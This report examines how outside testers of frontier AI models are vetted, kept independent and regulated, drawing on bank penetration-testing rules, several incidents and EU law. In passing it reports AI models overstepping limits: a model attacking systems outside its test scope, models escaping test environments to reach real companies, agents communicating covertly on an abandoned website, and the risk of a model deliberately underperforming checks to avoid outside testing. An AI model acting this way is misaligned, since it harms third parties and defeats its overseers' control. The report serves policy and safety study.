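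In 2014, the Bank of England launched CBEST, a scheme for testing the live systems of important financial firms. A threat intelligence provider first works out which criminals or hostile states might attack the firm, and how. Testers then imitate those attackers. Both the intelligence provider and the testing firm need accreditation through CREST, and regulators follow the test throughout. In 2018, the European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU, a similar framework for the EU. Testing live systems can crash them, as the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) acknowledges, so the authorities are strict about who may do it.

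### EU rules for attacking a live bank

The European Union has since made these tests compulsory for many financial companies through its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Under Article 26, companies that regulators select must test their live systems this way at least every three years. A company that uses its own staff must bring in external testers for every third test, and the EU's most significant banks may use only external testers.

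Article 27 sets five conditions for testers. They must:

- be "of the highest suitability and reputability"
- have the technical and organisational ability for the work, and specific expertise in it
- hold certification from an accreditation body in a member state, or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework
- supply an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of the test, including how they protect the client's confidential information
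- carry professional indemnity insurance.

The first condition is too vague to check. The third is weaker than it looks, because a tester with no certificate can meet it by following a code of conduct.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) supplies the numbers. These are its main requirements for external testers:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| References | At least five from earlier penetration tests or red team tests |
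| Experience | A manager with at least five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each; between them, at least five earlier assignments |
| Insurance | Full indemnity cover, including for misconduct and negligence |
| Separation | No work for a provider that is helping to defend the bank at the same time; no overlap with the staff who supply threat intelligence for the test |
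| Forbidden acts | Destroying equipment or adding systems to the scope without authorisation; making uncontrolled changes; deliberately interrupting critical functions; disclosing results without authorisation |
| Clean-up | Delete any passwords and keys obtained; tell the bank which accounts the testers got into; remove backdoors and other malware; shut down the channels that controlled them |

The clean-up rules also call for "scope and date kill switches", which stop the testers' tools from working outside the agreed systems or after the agreed date. These switches limit the damage from a mistake even if nobody notices it.

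Bank testers get at least 12 weeks for the attack itself, on top of the four weeks or so that the threat intelligence provider typically needs. Those 12 weeks are three times the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most tests of AI models. Part of the difference is that bank testers have to work slowly to avoid detection.

Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, so the bank finds out whether the staff who defend its systems notice an attack. AI developers could do something similar by occasionally having a trusted colleague misuse a tester's account without warning the security staff, to see how long the staff take to react.

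### What banks ask of a supplier

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) adds practical advice to the legal minimum. Testing firms should run background checks on testers before hiring them, and should provide the name, CV and role of each person who will do the work. Both the bank and the regulator's test manager must agree to any later change in the team. The test manager can also veto a testing firm that doesn't meet the requirements, so the decision isn't left only to a bank that may be in a hurry and a firm that wants the contract.

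A firm can't run the test if other work for the bank, past or present, creates a conflict of interest. The ECB defines such a conflict as a risk that secondary interests will unduly influence the firm's judgement. Under a similar rule in AI, Scale AI might have to show that it didn't soften its test reports in the hope of selling developers more training data.

The ECB also considers it "highly recommended to rotate service providers for every test", because a new firm brings different methods. Rotation would have greater drawbacks for an AI developer than for a bank, because few organisations can test frontier models, a new one needs time to learn the developer's systems, and each is another place from which secrets can leak. A developer that rotates testers should make sure the old one has destroyed the developer's data before the new one starts, so that the number of organisations holding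 its secrets doesn't grow with every test.

Banks and testers should agree before the test how the testers will destroy sensitive information afterwards. The ECB's sample contract also gives the bank a right to audit the testing firm and requires the firm to report security incidents immediately. Testers may not use what they learn at one bank in their work for another client.

A strict ban would be awkward for AI testers, because many attacks work on several companies' models. The sample contract offers a partial solution. Under it, testers who find a flaw in a widely used product, such as an operating system, tell the company that makes it. A contract for AI testing could similarly let a tester warn other developers about a type of attack without saying whose model it first worked on. The analogy isn't exact, since the models are separate products that share a weakness, so the developers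 would have to agree to the exception in advance.

### What a certificate proves

In August 2020, someone posted files on GitHub that appeared to come from NCC Group, a large British testing company. They included notes to help its staff pass CREST's exams, with descriptions of likely tasks. CREST opened an investigation. The leak made the certificates less informative, though it didn't show that any particular tester was incompetent. A client could no longer tell whether a certified tester had worked out how to break into the exam systems or had read about them beforehand.

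The ECB now advises banks to check whether the exam for a tester's certificate required technical tasks or only multiple-choice answers, whether anyone supervised it, and whether certificate holders ever have to retake it. The ECB also warns that the questions and answers to some exams are easy to find online.

The ECB's earlier guidance gave a CREST certificate as an example of what a threat intelligence manager should hold, and said three of that manager's five years of experience should come from financial projects, according to Security Boulevard's *TIBER Advice on Choosing Providers* (2022). The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2018) procurement guidelines now carry a notice that they are out of date. Their replacement recommends no particular certificates for testers and sets no minimum number of years in finance. The ECB explains that certificates come and go in different markets, and doesn't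 mention the exam leak as a reason. It tells banks to talk to the testers and find out what they know.

### Insiders who passed the checks

Vetting can also fail with competent people. HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. In July 2022, it disclosed that an employee had read customers' reports, then submitted the same flaws to those customers under a false name to collect the rewards. The employee had access to the reports from early April until late June and contacted seven customers. HackerOne identified the employee within about a day after one of them complained about a threatening message.

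HackerOne couldn't have prevented the resale by keeping the employee away from all reports, because handling reports was the employee's job. Its access logs mattered more, because they showed that one person had opened the reports that the supposed outsider was reselling. A testing organisation that stores attacks on AI models should keep similar logs and give its clients a contact who doesn't handle the reports.

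In a more serious case, US prosecutors in 2025 charged people whose job was to help victims of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ryan Goldberg had managed incident response at the security company Sygnia, and Kevin Martin had negotiated with ransomware gangs for the company DigitalMint. In 2023, they used a criminal group's BlackCat ransomware against several American companies and gave the group a share of the proceeds. One victim, a medical device maker, paid about $1.2 million. Both men pleaded guilty in December 2025.

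Both men had the kind of experience that clients look for in a penetration tester, though neither was one. A record check can find only offences that someone detected, and a referee can describe only the work they saw. Experience also makes a dishonest tester more dangerous. These cases show that a client needs controls that still work when the vetting was wrong, such as narrow permissions, logs and a second person to approve large exports. They don't show how often vetted people turn on their clients, and the rate may be very low.

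### Arrests at an Iowa courthouse

Honest, competent testers can get into trouble if their permission is unclear. In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired Coalfire, a security firm, to test its buildings and computer systems. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) describes the rules of engagement, the written agreement on what testers may attack and how. Coalfire's testers could pose as staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, but they couldn't force doors open or interfere with alarms.

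Early on 11 September, two of them, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, found an unlocked door at the Dallas County courthouse. They let it lock, then opened it by slipping a plastic cutting board through the gap. An alarm went off, and they waited for the police. When sheriff's deputies arrived, the testers showed them a letter describing the job, with the mobile numbers of state employees who could confirm it. The deputies reached some of the court officials listed and seemed satisfied.

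Then the sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and disagreed. He thought using a tool on the door amounted to forcing it. He also said the men had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. One person named in the letter didn't answer the phone, and another said he didn't believe the testers had permission to break into buildings. Leonard arrested the men. They spent nearly 24 hours in jail before being released on $100,000 bail, and prosecutors charged them with burglary and possessing burglary tools.

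The Iowa Judicial Branch and the Coalfire testers still disagree about what the contract covered. SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers* quotes the Judicial Branch's statement that it had not intended "the forced entry into a building". Court officials also said they hadn't expected any testing outside business hours. In their *Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the testers say the client specifically asked them to focus on entering covertly after hours. The Associated Press (2019) reported that a law firm the court hired to investigate found misunderstandings between the two sides, and that IT employees had made the agreement with Coalfire even though it included breaking into public buildings. The chief justice then issued new rules for security tests, according to KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse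 break-ins*.

Clearer wording would have avoided part of the dispute but might not have satisfied the sheriff. He maintained that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise the test, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that his company hadn't understood that the state owned some things at the site and the county owned others. The client had also asked Coalfire not to warn the local police, and state officials hadn't warned them either. At the state's own Judicial Branch Building, by contrast, a trooper who came across the testers checked their authorisation and let them carry on.

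Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them on 30 January 2020. DeMercurio and Wynn sued the county. In January 2026, more than six years after the arrests, they announced a settlement, which Reason puts at $600,000. They believe it confirms that their work was authorised, although a settlement isn't a court ruling. They also complain that Iowa has since restricted such tests, so the arrests may have left its buildings less secure.

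Some testers blamed Coalfire. Chris Nickerson, who runs a rival firm, said testing companies have to teach clients about these risks, for instance by asking whether the city, the state and the building's owner all agree to the test. McAndrew accepted that the trade had no standard way to handle the legal side. The same problem arises in AI testing, because a developer can let testers attack its model but can't give permission on behalf of the cloud company that hosts the test or the websites the model might visit. When models reached real companies from Irregular's test environment, nobody had asked those companies for permission.

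### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic had its own dispute over permission. Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of the US government's cost-cutting body DOGE, sells AI security tools to government agencies and companies. It used AI agents to look for flaws under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. The agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026).

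The fullest account in Chinese, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), draws on the *Washington Post*'s reading of Cathedral's draft report. The agents exploited weaknesses in business software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration, and reached meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and internal chat messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they hadn't reached customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the weights.

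Anthropic added that Cathedral had spent several days trying to break into its own software and turned to outside products only after failing. The 12-hour figure may still be right if it covers only the successful attempt. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It kept the affected software off until the supplier confirmed a fix.

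Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible. Both companies have something to gain from their version, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the *Post*. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

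Stamos may be right about the flaw even if Anthropic is right about the rules. A bug bounty is open to strangers, so its written rules have to cover what hired testers would settle by contract and conversation. Software from an outside supplier is the hardest case. Anthropic can give permission to look at its own data, but not necessarily to attack a product that belongs to someone else and may hold other customers' data too. The rules should therefore list which suppliers' products researchers may test and say how much data they may open to prove a flaw. One harmless record is usually enough, so researchers don't need to open sensitive ones, such as a colleague's salary. Researchers who use agents have to build that limit into the software, because an agent can open thousands of files before a person looks at the first.

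### What AI testing can borrow

Most of what protects a bank during a test would also help an AI developer, though each practice needs adapting.

The Iowa contract banned forcing doors, but the testers and the sheriff disagreed about whether using a cutting board to open one counted as force. An agreement to test an AI model can fail in the same way if the two sides interpret terms such as "internet access" or "safeguards" differently. They should define the scope of the test with written examples of what is and isn't allowed. They should also list who owns each system the model could reach, and either get the owner's permission or block the model's access to that system.

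The developer should know by name who will use its model, and should approve any replacements, as banks do with penetration testers. It should also ask who will supervise any automated agents, since one of METR's agents gave away a key.

The ECB suggests asking whether a tester's insurance policy covers activities outside the contract. AI developers should ask the same question, because a model that leaves its test environment is almost by definition acting outside the contract. An insurer that had only human testers in mind may not have decided whether it would pay in that case. Insurance can't recover stolen model weights, so it is more useful against accidents that harm other companies than against theft.

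The authorization letter in Iowa listed several emergency contacts, but one didn't pick up and another disagreed with the letter. Each contact should read the scope and agree to it in writing, and the testers should call every number before they start. Someone needs to be reachable on nights and weekends. UK AISI's agents first misbehaved on a Saturday in July 2026, and staff didn't stop them until the following Tuesday. At least one contact should have the authority to shut down the test without asking anyone.

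Penetration testers who work on banks remove the malware they installed. AI testers also have to find what the model left behind, which may include accounts it opened, packages it published and messages it sent. They need a full log of the model's actions to do this, and should give the developer a list of anything they couldn't remove. Kill switches would also help, by cutting the model's connections and revoking its credentials when the test ends.

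### Where the comparison breaks down

Penetration testing relies heavily on the threat of personal consequences. Testers know they can lose a licence, a job or their freedom if they attack the wrong system. A model has none of these to lose, and it may read the scope and still attack something outside it, as Mythos 5 did at UK AISI. The Commission's ban on adding out-of-scope systems works for a person who has signed a contract, but testers have to use network controls to enforce it on a model. Vetting the testers mostly helps to show whether they can do that.

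Flaws in AI models can also be harder to fix than flaws in a bank's software. When a penetration tester finds a missing password check, the bank can add one, and the tester can confirm that the attack no longer works. Training a model to resist an attack usually makes the attack less likely to succeed, but a reworded version may still work. OpenAI needed months of repeated attacks and repairs with UK AISI to make its safeguards against biological misuse hard to beat. Test reports on AI models can therefore stay dangerous for longer than those on banks. In deciding when to destroy a report, the developer should consider whether the attack still works, not only when the contract ends.

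Experience is much scarcer in AI testing. A manager with five years' experience of testing language models would have had to start by December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. Asking for five references would favour the few organisations that developers already use, and would exclude a newcomer with a better method. It would also exclude most of the biologists who judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a weapon. Many of them work in universities and have never done a penetration test.

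European bank rules offer two ways around this. In exceptional circumstances, the European Commission lets a bank hire testers who lack the usual references or experience, if the bank takes and records measures against the extra risk. The ECB also lets a test team consult specialists who need only pass a background check. A developer could treat an academic biologist as such a specialist. An experienced tester would hold the credentials and run the model, and the biologist would suggest questions and judge the answers under supervision. This would slow the biologist down, but fewer people would have direct access to a helpful-only model.

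AI testing still lacks a qualification that everyone accepts. Training companies sell certificates in AI red teaming, but as of December 2026 none seems to have the standing that CREST's have in British penetration testing. OpenAI concedes that embedded testing has no agreed standards yet either. The lack of an accepted certificate may matter little to developers, because CREST's exams leaked and the ECB has become cautious about certificates.

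Developers could learn more by watching candidates work. Models like those that Sheshadri and colleagues trained to hide odd behaviours could serve as a practical exam, because the examiner would know each model's hidden behaviour. A developer could give a testing team several such models and a time limit, then check what the team finds, how many false alarms it raises and whether it keeps to the agreed scope. The pass mark would have to be modest, since the AI investigator in that study often failed even with the best tool. The developer would also need to train new models for each round, or candidates would soon share the answers.

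## Can a tester paid and admitted by the developer report freely?

A tester that passes every check on its skill and honesty may still be unable to tell the public what it found. The developer usually chooses the tester, decides what it may see, and reads its report before anyone else. Testers still publish harsh conclusions, but they have more trouble publishing the evidence behind them, and the public often sees no sign that the developer acted on the findings. As Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their outside testing in September 2026, Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that questions remained about the state of the science and the field's independence.

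### The developer's levers

OpenAI never makes a tester's payment depend on the result, which removes the most direct financial pressure, but a tester that wants another contract still has a reason to be agreeable. A tester that turns down the fee can still depend on the developer for free use of its models. In March 2026, a thief used up about $600,000 of credits that a developer had given METR. A non-profit that had to buy that much model use could run far fewer tests.

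Continued access probably matters more than money, because nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. A developer can invite someone else next time instead of punishing a critical tester. Suppose five testers each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw. There is a 97% chance that at least one of them would miss it, and a developer that could predict which one could hire that tester. A tester picked at random would miss the flaw only half the time. Developers can't predict this exactly, but past reports give them a fair idea of whose methods are weak.

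The developer also sets the scope. In September, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman about METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Citing the *New York Times*, he said that OpenAI had dictated the terms and given the investigators data from only a single week. Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to communicate for weeks. A one-week window could easily miss activity like that. It is less clear whether OpenAI refused a request for more data. Blumenthal asked the company whether it had, and the investigators did get a fuller set of transcripts when they asked.

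Timing can have a similar effect. If testers get a model a few days before launch, their full report will usually appear after customers have started using the model.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published make the terms of the agreement itself confidential, so a tester may need permission to tell readers what restrictions it worked under. They also treat any snapshot of a model as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it by the time the tester wants to publish. If a tester finds that an early version is dangerous and OpenAI fixes the problem before launch, the evidence stays confidential because that version was never released, even though readers would learn a lot from it. One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model would probably be obsolete.

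### Vendors, non-profits and government institutes

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones appeared in several developers' system cards. Some received funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Most of their other funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The paper covers only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be more.

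A paid vendor has the most direct reason to please the developer. It has a reputation to protect, but mainly among developers, who may value discretion more than the public would. For example, Irregular timed its account of the 2026 break-ins to follow its customers' public comments.

Non-profits that refuse fees answer to their donors instead, and publicity can also influence their work. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that frightening discoveries about a new model do well in the media and on social media, which pushes testing organisations towards dramatic tests of what models can do. Leicht wants a clearer separation between running tests and campaigning to make others order them, and proposes that testing organisations become ordinary businesses with less of a mission, while government institutes and civil society groups hire and direct them. The change of client is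 the valuable part of this proposal, because a business that still worked for developers would have the same incentives as any other vendor.

A tester's temptation to alarm people doesn't cancel out its temptation to please the developer. A non-profit could exaggerate what a model can do and still be too polite about how the company behaves.

Government institutes don't need a developer's money, but they need its cooperation. US CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and a company that disliked CAISI's reports could decline to renew its agreement. A government may also want AI companies to invest in the country, or prefer to keep a finding about weapons secret. An institute may therefore be better placed to give a developer bad news privately than to publish it.

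Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. This is demanding, because almost any tester of unreleased models depends operationally on developers for access. The realistic aim is that no tester's survival should depend on a single developer's goodwill.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

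METR published several reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, under different terms. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examines Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. They call their review relatively lightweight.

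Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes in response to the company's comments but kept all its conclusions. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

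The withheld examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were free to publish that judgement, so the redactions didn't completely hide the problem. But without the examples, readers can't tell how much weaker the monitoring is, or whether another expert would agree.

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports the terms. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly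 whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had described three weeks earlier. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

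METR still disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out the same day, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR saw far more in November than in October, but readers could check less of its reasoning. This matters more because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. A third opinion would help most with ambiguous evidence, but nobody outside the two organisations could offer one.

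METR has found some ways to show readers such limits. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report says so. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report, with a list of the differences, because Anthropic was about to revise the report. If METR had published only the later version, readers might never have learned what it thought of the original report.

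### Do companies act on the findings?

Publishing a finding doesn't guarantee that the developer will do anything about it. In November 2026, Stephen Casper, who had earlier made the case for white-box access, and three co-authors tried to measure how often developers respond. Their study, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, narrowed a large collection of published findings in stages:

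- They gathered 449 reports on frontier models, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026.
- They identified 1,120 distinct findings in those reports.
- They classified 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.
- Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance.
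- For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public.

The researchers counted a response only if the company described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. By that standard, companies responded to 25 of the 179 findings. They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

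The 86% figure shows only how often the public can't see a response. A developer that fixes a flaw quietly, or announces the fix without crediting the tester, counts as not having responded. Developers sometimes have good reason to say little, since a detailed description of a fix can help attackers look for a way round it. The sample also leaves out findings that testers reported only in private. Developers may respond best to those, because they can still change the model before its release. The figure also depends on someone's judgment of whether each response was proportionate to the risk.

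Even so, testers lose influence if a developer can let a report pass without comment, because their main power is the prospect of publication. The Belfer Center study compares AI testing with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the repairs. A developer could start more simply by replying in writing to each serious finding, saying whether it has fixed the problem, disputes the finding or accepts the risk.

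### The dismissals at OpenAI

Testers who work inside a company rely on its employees to explain what they see. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said in a statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, that a thorough investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

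The three researchers give a different account. Kelvin Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported for the Associated Press that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

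OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers mishandled or who received it. Korbak tied only his own dismissal to METR, so it would be wrong to say that the company fired three people for talking to an outside tester. Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR but shared something he wasn't allowed to, or OpenAI may have applied a vague rule strictly to someone whose candour it didn't welcome. The public evidence doesn't show which of these happened, if either did.

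The dismissals could make outside testing harder, whichever account is right. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI talked about their departure has discouraged open disagreement inside the company. Employees who aren't sure what they may tell a tester have a strong reason to say as little as possible. Anthropic's arrangement with METR partly addresses this, because the company encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. A developer could go further by writing down what staff may discuss with each tester and naming someone who can settle doubtful cases the same day.

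### Reasons for secrecy

Some secrecy protects the public, because a report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards would help criminals. Anthropic gives another reason for secrecy, which is that some information relevant to safety, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

Redactions of trade secrets are harder to judge. Anthropic can argue that publishing the secrets would help rivals build powerful models faster and so increase the danger for everyone. But these redactions also protect its profits, and readers can't tell which motive led to a particular one. METR at least sees the original text, so its opinion on whether a redaction was fair carries some weight.

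*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post by Canada's AI safety institute, suggests a workable division between what to publish and what to withhold. According to UK AISI's summary in a round-up of posts by national institutes, it says evaluators should state clearly what a test was for and how they carried it out, but withhold sensitive details such as datasets on weapons or hacking and insights into how to break safeguards. Withholding such details also protects the tester's secret questions from ending up in training data. This division would leave developers little reason to hide that a test took place, that the model failed, or how serious the failure was.

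### Testers without a contract

Researchers who test a public model without an invitation have no contract to lose, and nobody has to approve their text. But the developer can close their accounts, and they may be breaking its terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini could threaten US national security. The companies' policies didn't allow anyone to bypass the models' safeguards to find out.

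In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise a safe harbor to people who test in good faith and follow set rules. The legal part would protect these researchers from lawsuits, and the technical part would protect their accounts from suspension. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support that March. They pointed out that people who look for flaws in ordinary software already have voluntary promises from companies, established customs for reporting flaws, and safeguards from the US Department of Justice.

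Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. Stanford HAI repeated that finding in February 2025. Yet many AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounty programmes, which give partial protection because they cover only the targets and methods the company lists. Researchers and companies can easily disagree about what those include, as Cathedral and Anthropic did. Companies revise their terms often, so a researcher should read the current ones before starting.

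The main difficulty with safe harbor is recognising good faith. Someone trying to distil a model or build a weapon can also claim to be a researcher, as some of the people behind fraudulent Anthropic accounts did. Developers could let a university or another independent body vouch for applicants, so that the company does not choose its own critics. Safe harbor also does not help a tester who needs an unreleased model or its reasoning traces. It would mostly lead to more testing after release, by people the developer would not have chosen.

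### Ways to make testers more independent

Pooled funding would break the link between a tester and a particular client. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic money is unpredictable and too small for the number of assessments needed. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum bring together the founding members and provide the first money. The Forum belongs to the developers, however, so they could still control the budget collectively unless the fund had a separate board. A company could also refuse to pay and still benefit from the others' contributions. Taxes would solve both problems but would let politicians decide how much testing takes place.

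Money from a common fund doesn't help much if the developer still picks the tester. Under random assignment, an independent body would draw a name from a list of qualified organisations, so developers couldn't favour lenient ones. The list would be short, though, because few organisations can run realistic hacking tests and some have conflicts of interest. A specialist in biology can't replace one in deception, so the body could draw separately for each subject, but in some subjects it might have only two or three names. Frequent changes of tester would have the same drawbacks as rotation.

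A contractual right to publish, like the one in Anthropic's agreement with METR, prevents the developer from vetoing a report, but November's redactions show how much a developer can still remove. As a safeguard, an arbitrator could read the disputed passage and rule within a week or so. The arbitrator would need the trust of both sides and secure access to the most sensitive material, which few people have.

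Disclosure costs least and doesn't need anyone's cooperation beyond the two parties. A tester could attach a page to every report that covers:

- what the developer paid, including free use of its models
- which versions the tester examined, with what safeguards, and for how many days
- what the tester asked for and didn't get
- who read the draft, what they changed, and whether any redaction affected the conclusions.

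METR already discloses some of the conditions of its tests. Disclosure doesn't give a tester more access, and readers may stop noticing it if every report carries similar warnings. But it lets readers tell a six-week investigation from a three-day one, and it makes refusing access slightly embarrassing for the developer.

Testers have more bargaining power if they all ask for the same things. AEF-1, a standard written by the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for a tester's independence, access and transparency. The Forum is a group of testing organisations that includes METR and Transluce. A small organisation can point to the standard during negotiations without seeming difficult. But the standard is voluntary, and to uphold it, members would have to turn down companies they depend on. A developer that dislikes the conditions can hire a firm that hasn't signed up, unless the law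 requires developers to admit testers on similar terms.

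## Who sets the rules, and who is liable when a test does harm?

Few laws yet require developers to give outside testers access. As of December 2026, the most detailed rules are in a voluntary EU code, and in 2028 Illinois will become the first American state to require independent audits. If a model broke into a company's systems during a test, the company would have to rely on older laws written for human hackers and careless businesses. No court has decided whose intention counts when a model acts on its own.

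### What the EU's code expects

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to do this and specifies four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

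A developer that signs the code agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders test a model for these risks as part of the full assessment it makes before release. There are two exceptions:

- The model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through a full assessment or was on sale before the code appeared. It must raise no new kind of danger and score no higher on quick benchmarks.
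- The developer searched early and couldn't find a qualified tester. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

A new flagship model should rarely qualify for the first exception, because it usually scores higher than its predecessor. But under the exception, whether outsiders run thorough tests depends on the results of the developer's own quick ones, so a model that deliberately underperformed on the quick tests could escape outside testing.

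Testers should get "adequate" access. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal activity, gradients, token probabilities, reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, past test results, enough computing power, and engineering help to find bugs or refusals that lower a score. The code doesn't say which tests justify which access, a gap that Charnock and colleagues try to fill with their three levels.

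To qualify, testers need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience of testing models, suitable security protocols and an agreement to protect confidential information. The code gives examples of suitable qualifications for testing teams, such as a PhD, having developed a widely used test, or three years of relevant work. An academic could meet these more easily than the EU's rules for bank testers. Contractors who might be able to read or change unreleased model weights also need a background check.

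None of these conditions covers whether a tester can keep a model inside its test environment. Irregular could probably have met all of them in the spring of 2026, even with its open internet connection.

The code defines an independent tester as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A firm that charges an ordinary fee may still qualify, but one that earns most of its income from a single developer might not. The European Commission has been consulting experts on more detailed requirements.

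Developers also agree not to store or analyse testers' prompts or the model's answers without express permission. This keeps test questions secret but limits the developer's monitoring, so a contract should state what the developer may log.

Developers agree to give an adequate number of independent testers free access to the model after its release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to publish the criteria for choosing them. They promise not to retaliate against testers who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. These terms are close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but they protect only the testers the developer has accepted.

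### What the AI Office can enforce

Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to comply with the AI Act and can expect more requests for information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed by May 2026 and Meta had not, as Christoph noted in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026).

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and order developers to withdraw them from the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph warns that the unit responsible for the most advanced models is small.

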